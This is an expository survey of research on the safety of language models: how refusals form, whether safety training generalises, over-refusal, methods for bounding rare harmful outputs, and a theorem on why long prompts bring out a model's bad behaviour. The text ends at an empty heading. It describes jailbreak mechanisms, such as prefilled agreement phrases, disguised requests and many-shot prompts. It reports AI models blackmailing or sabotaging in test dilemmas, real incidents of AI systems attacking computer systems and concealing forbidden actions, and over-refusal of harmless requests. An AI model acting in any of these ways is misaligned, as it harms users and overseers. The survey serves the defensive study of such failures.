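Diffusion language models start with an answer that is all blanks. At each step, they predict a token for every blank and keep some of those tokens, until no blanks remain. The first tokens they keep can therefore be anywhere in the answer.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream. When these models refused, "sorry" and "can't" typically became the top predictions within the first 8% of steps and the first 2 to 8% of positions. To separate the effects of timing and position, Wang and colleagues fixed a short phrase in the answer before the first step and varied its place. A phrase of agreement at the very start raised the safety-trained LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers from 1.3% to 93.9%. The same phrase three quarters of the way through the answer raised it to 29.7%. Dream's rate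 rose from 1.9% to 74.1% with the phrase at the start, but only to 5.1% with the phrase near the end. Early decisions therefore affected safety in both models, though in Dream mostly when they concerned the opening of the answer.

A refusal signal appeared at some step in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model fixed a refusal token in place in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of its safe answers. Wang and colleagues propose a decoding rule that fixes a refusal token in place once the signal has persisted. The rule needs no further training and made attacks on both models succeed less often.

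### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Developers can't train a model on every request, so the case for safety training depends on how well it generalises. Two studies from May 2026 provide some of the best evidence that it can generalise.

Han and colleagues worked with pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, and a disguised version of the same request. The model in training answers the disguised version. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees only the plain request and computes how probable each token of that answer would be. The training signal for token t is

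$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_T is the teacher, x̃ is the disguised request and x is the plain one. Training reduces this difference, so the model learns to answer the disguised request as it would have answered the plain one. Because the current model generates the answers, training corrects its own mistakes. An older, supervised version of the method instead trains the model to imitate a fixed set of refusals.

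Han and colleagues trained both versions on 100 harmful requests. They then trained a separate automated attacker against each model and tested each attacker on 83 requests that the models had not seen in training. Each attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each request.

| Model | No consistency training | Supervised version | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
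| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of requests for which the attacker succeeded*

A hundred examples therefore protected the models against an attacker that adapted to them, on requests the models had never seen. The same method reduced how often models adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, from 15.4% to 8.1% on average.

The jailbreak test used only 83 requests, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.4%. The attacker also started from the same family of disguises that the models had seen in training, and Han and colleagues didn't test other kinds. The title's "minimal capability degradation" doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on a mathematics test and from 57.1% to 37.9% on a science test. The larger gpt-oss-20b lost only about two points in mathematics with the on-policy version,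 but fell from 90.6% to 6.8% with the supervised version. The supervised model's perfect record against the attacker means little, because it had lost most of its other abilities.

Anthropic's study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), tested transfer between situations that differ much more. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

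A dataset of ordinary conversations achieved the same 1% rate with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

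The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit. Models trained directly on the dilemmas did well on the test but didn't improve on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training hasn't covered a situation. In the formula, the reward then has little effect and the reference probabilities remain. This suggests changing the reference model too. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus specifically on blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training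 on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

These experiments measured what Claude did in dilemmas, so they don't show directly that a model will refuse to write harmful text. But they are evidence against the claim that training only teaches a model to handle the cases it has seen. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't guarantee the same result in other situations.

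Automated research may make known failures quicker to fix. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark scores for ten kinds of alignment failure without reducing capabilities. Training directly on dilemmas also improved the score on its target test, but that improvement didn't generalize.

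Other researchers at Anthropic are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had been using the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* for several generations of models.

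The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey judges training in general, as developers practise it, while Kutasov and colleagues found large differences between kinds of training, and demonstrations of good behaviour were among the weaker kinds. Training can generalise well, but developers can't yet assume that it will for a new dataset, so they have to check with tests unlike the training data.

### Refusing too much

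Refusal training can also generalise too far, leading models to refuse harmless requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more of the toxic prompts and more of the harmless prompts that merely looked toxic. The two larger models eventually refused more than 90% of the toxic prompts, but models also refused over 20% of the harmless ones that looked toxic. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% at one stage.

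Lu and colleagues explain this by how training on one prompt affects another. Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers, and two prompts influence each other strongly if they call for similar adjustments. Toxic prompts do, which is why 1,000 examples can protect against many more. Prompts that only look toxic also called for similar adjustments throughout training, so the same mechanism causes the unnecessary refusals.

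To remedy this, they add an earlier stage of training that teaches the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. They report that this reduces unnecessary refusals while preserving safety. However, they took the harmless prompts for that stage from one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the other four are better evidence.

A high rate of unnecessary refusals is avoidable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model refused only 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context. Such requests are easier to judge than short questions that contain a word like "kill", so the figure isn't comparable with the 20% that Lu and colleagues found.

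## Measuring the unsafe probability that remains

The simplest way to measure how much unsafe probability remains after training is to run the model many times and count the failures. As in the earlier example of 100,000 clean prompts, a model with failure rate $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure. When $p$ is small, this is about $e^{-pn}$, and setting it to 5% gives

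$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Many papers instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which has an upper end of about 3.7/n. The 4.4% limit given earlier for 83 clean results comes from a two-sided interval.

The service that Emde and colleagues describe, which handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one failure a year, needs a failure rate of about 10^−9. Its owner would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to support that rate by testing, which is nearly ten years of the service's traffic. A single failure would raise the number to about 4.7 billion. Busier services need even lower rates. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted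 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could still occur thousands of times a day at that scale.

When testers draw their prompts from real traffic, a few very dangerous prompts can have little effect on the average failure rate. Testers who repeat one prompt learn the failure rate for that prompt only.

### Repeating the same request

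Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, repeated each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. The requests contained no jailbreaks, and all five models had received safety training. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
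| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*Share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer*

A request counts in the last column if even one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so the models may still have refused almost every time. But a test with one answer per request would miss most of these failures, and it can rank models wrongly. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

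Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, an older statistical method for rare events. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that refuses less often, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the change. If $p$ is the probability of an answer under the original model, $q$ its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

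$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives the same answer once in 10. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers.

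In the experiments, these estimates generally agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so it doesn't test the method where harm is rarest. The method also gives an estimate rather than a bound, and the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model can give.

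Liu and colleagues generate many answers in parallel with the original model, so they don't need an unsafe version. Their program pauses at set points, copies the partial answers that look likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. It divides each partial answer's weight equally among its copies. If one with a weight of 1/100 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/1,000. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. Poor predictions about which partial answers will become harmful make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. Researchers can reuse the same answers if they later change their definition of harm.

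These methods are new. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Adding up the likely continuations

Kapoor and colleagues add up probabilities directly instead of counting sampled answers. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all continuations up to a given length that a judge would call harmful:

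$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, J(x,y)=1} P(y \mid x)$$

Here L is the length in tokens, and J(x, y) is 1 if the judge labels continuation y as harmful. The judge is usually another language model. The full sum has too many terms to compute, so Kapoor and colleagues approximate it by including only the likely continuations, a method they call bounded continuation analysis.

The method builds a tree that starts at the prompt and adds one token per branch. At each point, it keeps only the next tokens that pass both the top-p cut-off, here called α, and the top-k cut-off, without rescaling their probabilities. After L tokens, the judge labels every continuation in the tree, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

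If the limit of k tokens never applies, each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, so the tree covers at least α^L. This bound shrinks quickly with length, and with α = 0.95 and L = 20 it is only about 36%. Kapoor and colleagues used α = 0.99 and L = 8, which would guarantee 92%, but they also set k to 2. The guarantee fails whenever the two most likely tokens together have less than 99% of the probability. Eight tokens are also only five or six English words, so the judge sees little more than the opening of an answer.

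Four small open models gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. Their harmful reachability nevertheless differed by a factor of about 100, from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B, with two Qwen2.5 models at 0.004.

To test whether these openings predict real failures, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with 18 known jailbreak wordings, sampled 100 answers to each combination, and had a different judge label them. Prompts with higher harmful reachability tended to produce more harmful answers, with a rank correlation between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 would mean that both measures put the prompts in the same order). Harmful reachability is therefore a useful but rough guide to which prompts to test first. A low value for a plain request gives little assurance if attackers can reword it. The highest value across the 18 wordings was about 0.91 for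 the two Qwen models and 0.144 for Llama.

Because the tree keeps the model's own probabilities, the harmful share inside it is a lower bound on the true harmful reachability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) proves this kind of bound for a similar tree. Counting everything outside the tree as harmful gives an upper bound. With 36% coverage, that upper bound would be 64% even if the tree contained no harmful text.

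Nazeri and colleagues also look for unlikely harmful branches. Their program scores each partial answer by its probability and by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers, then extends the highest-scoring one. Bad scores waste computing time but can't make the lower bound wrong, because each harmful branch adds only its true probability to the bound. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, the program proved that the probability of harm was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found no failures, which put the probability between zero and 5%, so the two results together still leave a very wide range.

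A lower bound can show that training has failed on a prompt. Only an upper bound on harm can show that it has succeeded.

### Proving limits from both sides

Wadhwa and colleagues compute both limits with their algorithm, BEAVER. It works best for rules where later text can't undo a violation, such as a ban on leaking email addresses. A program can therefore discard a partial text as soon as it breaks such a rule, along with every possible continuation.

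The program stores the texts that still pass in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same opening share a branch. The texts at the ends of the branches form the frontier. Some are finished, because they end with the end marker, and the others could continue. The total probability of the finished texts is a lower bound on the probability that the model's response passes. Adding the probability of the unfinished texts gives an upper bound, since all their continuations might pass.

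At first the trie holds only the empty text, so the limits are 0% and 100%. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the unfinished text with the highest probability.
2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Discard the continuations that break the rule and add the rest to the trie.
4. Recompute the two limits.

The four-token toy model from the start can serve as an example, with the rule that a text must not contain "recipe". In the first round, the program extends the empty text. It discards "recipe" (0.7%) and records the end marker (0.2%) as a finished text. "Sorry" (97.3%) and "sure" (1.8%) are unfinished texts.

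In the second round, the program extends "sorry". Suppose the next token is the end marker 98% of the time, "sorry" 1%, "sure" 0.5% and "recipe" 0.5%. The finished text "sorry" then has a probability of 0.973 × 0.98, or 95.4%. The program discards "sorry recipe", which has a probability of 0.5%.

| | Finished (lower limit) | Unfinished | Discarded | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
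| After round 1 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| After round 2 | 95.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

*Probabilities are rounded, so a row may not add up to exactly 100%*

After two runs of the model, the probability of breaking the rule is certain to lie between 1.2% and 4.4%. The next round would extend "sure". Since "recipe" follows "sure" 83% of the time, the upper limit on the probability of obeying the rule would fall to 97.3%, which would raise the lower limit on the probability of breaking it from 1.2% to 2.7%.

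The limits are valid after every round because each text that passes is either already finished or a continuation of an unfinished text in the frontier. To save time and memory, the program drops very unlikely tokens. It counts their probability towards the upper limit, as if they would all pass, so that limit remains valid.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on four rules. They called a prompt risky if the upper limit on the probability of following the rule fell below 90%, which proves that at least 10% of the model's responses to it break the rule. For six of the models, they compared BEAVER with a baseline verifier that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER could run the model 100 times per prompt, and the baseline about 1,000 times.

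| Rule | Prompts | Maximum length | Risky (BEAVER) | Risky (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked email address | 100 | 16 tokens | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| No insecure code | 204 | 32 tokens | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| No agreement with a stereotype | 320 | 48 tokens | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| No toxic language | 318 | 32 tokens | 10.3% | 4.0% |

*Share of prompts proved risky, averaged over six models*

With a tenth of the budget, BEAVER found about two and a half to three times as many risky prompts as the sampling baseline on three of the rules. It had no advantage on email addresses, where the responses are so short that sampling covers most of them. On longer responses, the baseline keeps drawing the same likely texts and completes each response even after the text has broken the rule.

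Results for the same model also varied greatly between rules. Phi-4 was risky on 57% of the email prompts but on none of the prompts about stereotypes or toxicity. Mistral Nemo was risky on 82% of the stereotype prompts and 2% of the toxicity prompts. The prompts for code, stereotypes and toxicity included instructions that encouraged the model to break the rule, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use.

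A prompt that BEAVER doesn't prove risky may still be risky. BEAVER proved 9% of the email prompts risky for Llama 3.2 3B, the lowest share among the 12 models, but it used nearly its whole budget on that model without bringing the upper and lower limits close together.

BEAVER is currently good at exposing a serious risk on a given prompt, but much weaker at showing that training has removed one. In the experiments, it stopped once its upper and lower limits were within one percentage point of each other, and the tokens it had dropped accounted for 2% to 8% of the probability on average. It therefore mostly could not prove failure rates far below 1%, let alone 10^−9.

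### From one prompt to many

Each measurement above applies to one exact wording of a prompt, whereas some decoding rules have bounds that hold for every prompt. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimated probability of harm from about one in a million to 19%.

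One remedy is to sample the prompts as well. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 random adversarial openings from a fixed source, placed each before the same email prompt, and ran BEAVER on the results. For Llama 3.2 3B, 29 of the 50 combinations were risky, so they estimated with 95% confidence that between 43% and 72% of openings from that source would give a risky prompt. The statistical estimate is needed only for the choice of opening, because BEAVER's proof covers the model's responses to each prompt.

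Developers may be more interested in the single worst prompt that users will send. If they can test 1,000 prompts but expect 100,000, the worst of the 100,000 will probably be more dangerous than any they tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much more dangerous. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the probability that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

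$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψ_n is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

This means that when the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponent is multiplied by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−9, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−6. The exponent has gone from −9 to −6, so the fraction is two thirds. The forecast is then 10^−4 for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460, for one in 100,000. A developer could therefore see no failures in testing and still have good reason to expect some after release.

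Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

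Most of these tests counted only one particular sentence as harmful, because its probability is quick to compute. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any sampled answer that contained a key term as harmful. In that experiment, the method was right in 75% of its forecasts of whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates, with good results. But their task was easier because they forecast from 30% of their prompts to the other 70% and split the prompts at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups.

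Like the 3/n rule, the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecasts also cover at most about a thousand times as many prompts as were tested, whereas a large service handles billions.

### Access to the model and errors by the judge

The tree methods need the probabilities of all the likely next tokens, and Angell and colleagues also need to alter the model's internal activations. Outside researchers can therefore use these methods only on models they can download. The models described here are mostly small, with at most 30 billion parameters in the safety tests. Jones and colleagues could study Claude because most of them worked at Anthropic. Response length is a harder problem than access because the number of branches grows exponentially with length.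 Kapoor and colleagues examined 8 tokens and Wadhwa and colleagues at most 48, while current models can write many thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues allow full answers, but they tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer.

All of these methods also depend on a judge, and its errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful. In 10,000 answers to the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, even if every answer is harmless. In 3 billion trials, the same judge would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Such errors could explain some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found with repeated sampling, and they name the judge as a possible source of error.

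Simple rules make fewer random mistakes but can measure the wrong thing. In the test on Llama 3.2 3B, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three terms, so their bound is exact for those terms but only loosely related to danger. Wadhwa and colleagues used a classifier and failed a text as soon as its toxicity score passed 0.5. A response that quotes an insult and then condemns it could fail that test.

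Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If a judge never detects a certain kind of harm, all of these methods will estimate its probability as zero, however many answers the judge checks.

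## Why a prompt can raise a small probability

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can make Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful answer. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) offers a general explanation, treating a safety-trained model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Before any prompt, the bad generator has a small weight α. That weight rises when the prompt contains text that the bad generator would be much more likely to write than the good one, and after enough such text the whole model behaves almost like the bad generator.

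### The theorem

If P₋ is the bad part and P₊ the good part, the model gives a text s the probability

$$P(s) = \alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)$$

Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behaviour such as politeness. They assume that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, and that the two parts differ by at least β per sentence. So in text generated by the bad part, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ grows on average by more than β with each sentence.

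Under these assumptions, they prove that for any ε above zero some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural ones.

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Suppose someone reads a text and wants to know which part wrote it. They start with odds of α to 1 − α in favour of the bad part, then multiply by P₋(s)/P₊(s), because the text is evidence for whichever part was more likely to write it. A mixture continues a text in the same way, with each part's weight depending on how well it predicted the text so far. The bad part's new weight is

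$$\frac{\alpha\, P_-(s)}{\alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)}$$

The logarithm of the ratio averages more than βn over the bad part's texts of n sentences, so it must exceed βn for at least one of them. Using that text as the prompt multiplies the odds by at least e^(βn).

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. At the low end of both ranges, α is about 1 in 66 million and each sentence multiplies the odds by 148.

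| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

With ε = 0.1, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences. Most of the change happens between the third sentence and the fourth, so tests with shorter prompts would show little of it. The theorem proves only that such a prompt exists. The prompt may be hard to find, and shorter ones may also work.

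### Lowering a probability and removing it

Halving α adds (log 2)/β to the required length, which is about 0.14 of a sentence when β is 5. Making α a million times smaller adds 2.8 sentences. Only α = 0 changes the outcome, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) base their argument in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* on the same distinction. They call training "support-preserving" if it changes the probabilities of outputs without making any output impossible, and they point out that no amount of such reweighting can delete an output. When they put filters around a range of current models, the rate of harmful output fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining cases could be false alarms.

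Even if a model gives every text a positive probability, a prompt may not be able to make bad text more likely. Imagine a program that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence 1% of the time. It can produce any number of bad sentences in a row, but no prompt raises the 1%. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this program. If the program contained a part with weight α that always wrote bad sentences, the probability of n bad sentences in a row could never fall below α. But that probability is 0.01^n, which falls below any positive α as n grows.

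The theorem therefore applies only if the model has a bad part that stays bad, as well as a chance of bad output. Training could in principle remove such a part without making any text impossible, by teaching the model to return to good behaviour after a lapse. Qi and colleagues' examples of harmful answers that turn into refusals teach something similar. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) supports that approach with a general theory of sudden shifts in generated text. Li and colleagues show that such shifts arise whenever a generator settles into one part of a mixture, and argue that training on corrections can help a model get back out.

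### Safety instructions, conversations and repeated answers

Developers often place a fixed safety instruction before the user's text. In the mixture model, the instruction is evidence for the good part, so a prompt has to outweigh it. Wolf and colleagues prove that the extra length needed is at most

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

Here |s₀| is the length of the instruction in sentences, β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence for the good part, and σ measures how much that evidence varies. The result holds with probability 1 − δ. One set of measurements on Llama 2 gave estimates of 20 for β, 30 for β′ and 50 for σ². With these values and δ = 0.1, a four-sentence instruction adds at most about nine sentences. A longer instruction adds more, but the total is always finite.

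In a conversation, the model's own replies also count as evidence. If the user's first message is too short to bring out the bad part, the model will probably refuse, which makes later refusals more likely. The user then has to add text roughly in proportion to the length of the model's replies. Wolf and colleagues prove that a long enough conversation can still bring out the bad part.

Some services generate n answers and show only the one that scores best. Even with perfect scoring, the user gets a bad answer when all n are bad. This best-of-n selection adds (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt, the same number as dividing α by n would add. With β = 5, choosing from 100 answers adds 0.9 of a sentence.

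### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, which is now several generations old. They studied two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly as a stand-in for that part.

For agreeableness, (log 1/α)/β came to about three sentences, based on how quickly the chat model's predictions approached those of a bad copy. The model's answers also turned bad after a prompt of roughly that length. The default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. These results come from ten prompts per behaviour, with 32 answers at each length. Wolf and colleagues judged each answer by its first sentence alone.

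The same test on the base model gave an estimated β between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Safety training may therefore lower α but raise β, making bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out once a prompt points towards it. For example, if training raised log 1/α from 4 to 18 and β from 1 to 5, the bad part would start out about a million times rarer, but the theorem's prompt length for ε = 0.1 would fall from 7.7 sentences to 4.3.

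Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture, and there is little evidence for it. The two models received differently formatted prompts, which could account for some of the difference in β. Also, after one sentence the chat model gave only good answers, while the base model was already giving bad ones.

### Do real models split in two?

Any model's output can be written as a mixture, meaning a weighted sum of parts, for example one for each source of training text. It is harder to meet the requirement that one part stays bad after every prompt and remains distinct from the rest. Wolf and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the internal states of two Llama models to tell good statements from bad ones, with about 95% accuracy on average across 100 behaviours. This shows that the models represent the difference, but a model could do so without generating text as a mixture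 of this kind.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested the two-part assumption more directly on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They fitted statistical models with one to four clusters to its internal states during responses. Two clusters did best on a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises complexity, with 96,813 against 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one (lower is better). This is reasonable evidence for two modes in that experiment, but the contexts contained varying mixtures of safe and harmful examples, so the clusters may partly reflect that design.

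More evidence comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its internal numbers. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for how fast a Bayesian learner would pick up a pattern and fitted it to real models. They compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour returned when the prompt contained enough examples of it. They suggest that instruction training may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change what the model knows about a behaviour.

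Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that language models apply Bayes' rule. Across seven instruction-trained models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three formulas that don't assume Bayesian learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) uses a simple power law to describe the same kind of relapse in Llama 3.1 8B. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies the Bayesian account to defences written into the prompt, but assumes that it holds.

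Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, because they made predictions. They measured how Llama 3.1 8B's yes-or-no answers changed as they gave it up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. In their theory, examples supply evidence, and steering changes the starting odds. The predicted switching points, where the new persona became more likely than not, correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

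That is impressive accuracy for a formula with four fitted numbers. But Bigelow and colleagues mostly chose personas they expected the model to adopt within 128 examples, so the experiment can't show that every suppressed behaviour will return. Also, the formula describes averages over many prompts rather than single answers.

### Does the evidence keep adding up?

The theorem assumes that each new sentence supplies at least β of evidence on average, however long the prompt already is. Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. In their model, total evidence grows in proportion to N^(1−η), where N is the number of examples and η is between 0 and 1.

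Wolf and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in an appendix. If the difference between the parts shrinks in the same way, n sentences still supply total evidence of at least βn^(1−η), which grows without limit. The theorem still holds, but the prompts must be longer. With η = 0.5 and the earlier values, the required length rises from 4.3 sentences to about 19. Halving α then adds 1.2 sentences instead of 0.14, so further safety training has a larger effect.

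The outcome would be different if the total evidence levelled off. If it never exceeded 10, for example, a bad part with log 1/α = 18 could never have a weight above about 0.03%, however long the prompt. No experiment described here shows such a limit for harmful behaviour in general, but some behaviours may have one.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. Current models accept prompts far longer than five sentences, so this offers little reassurance. If β stays at 5, α would have to be below about 10^−2170 for a limit of 1,000 sentences to rule out the theorem's prompt. With η = 0.5, an α below about 10^−67 would be enough. Even then, the limit wouldn't prove the model safe, because a prompt shorter than the one the formula gives might also work.

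### Adding evidence for the good part

If prompts work by supplying evidence, a defender can supply evidence too. Zhang and colleagues found that adding eight harmless examples to the prompt made jailbreaks less effective but also made the models less useful. The average benchmark score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and from 59.2 to 56.1 for one with 2 billion.

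Zhang and colleagues therefore added a detector that estimates how risky each input is. The system answers low-risk inputs normally, refuses high-risk ones, and adds harmless examples only to those in between. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier defences of this kind. However, the protection now depends partly on the detector. If it wrongly rates an input as low-risk, the system adds no examples.

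*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives a rival explanation of the same attacks, in which a long harmful context acts like a small amount of further training and gradually moves the model's internal state away from the region associated with refusal. Adding one fixed safety example at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attacks' success, with little loss of usefulness. If every example carried equal weight, one example should hardly offset a long series, so a Bayesian account can explain this result only if the final example counts for much more than the others.

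### A statistical argument

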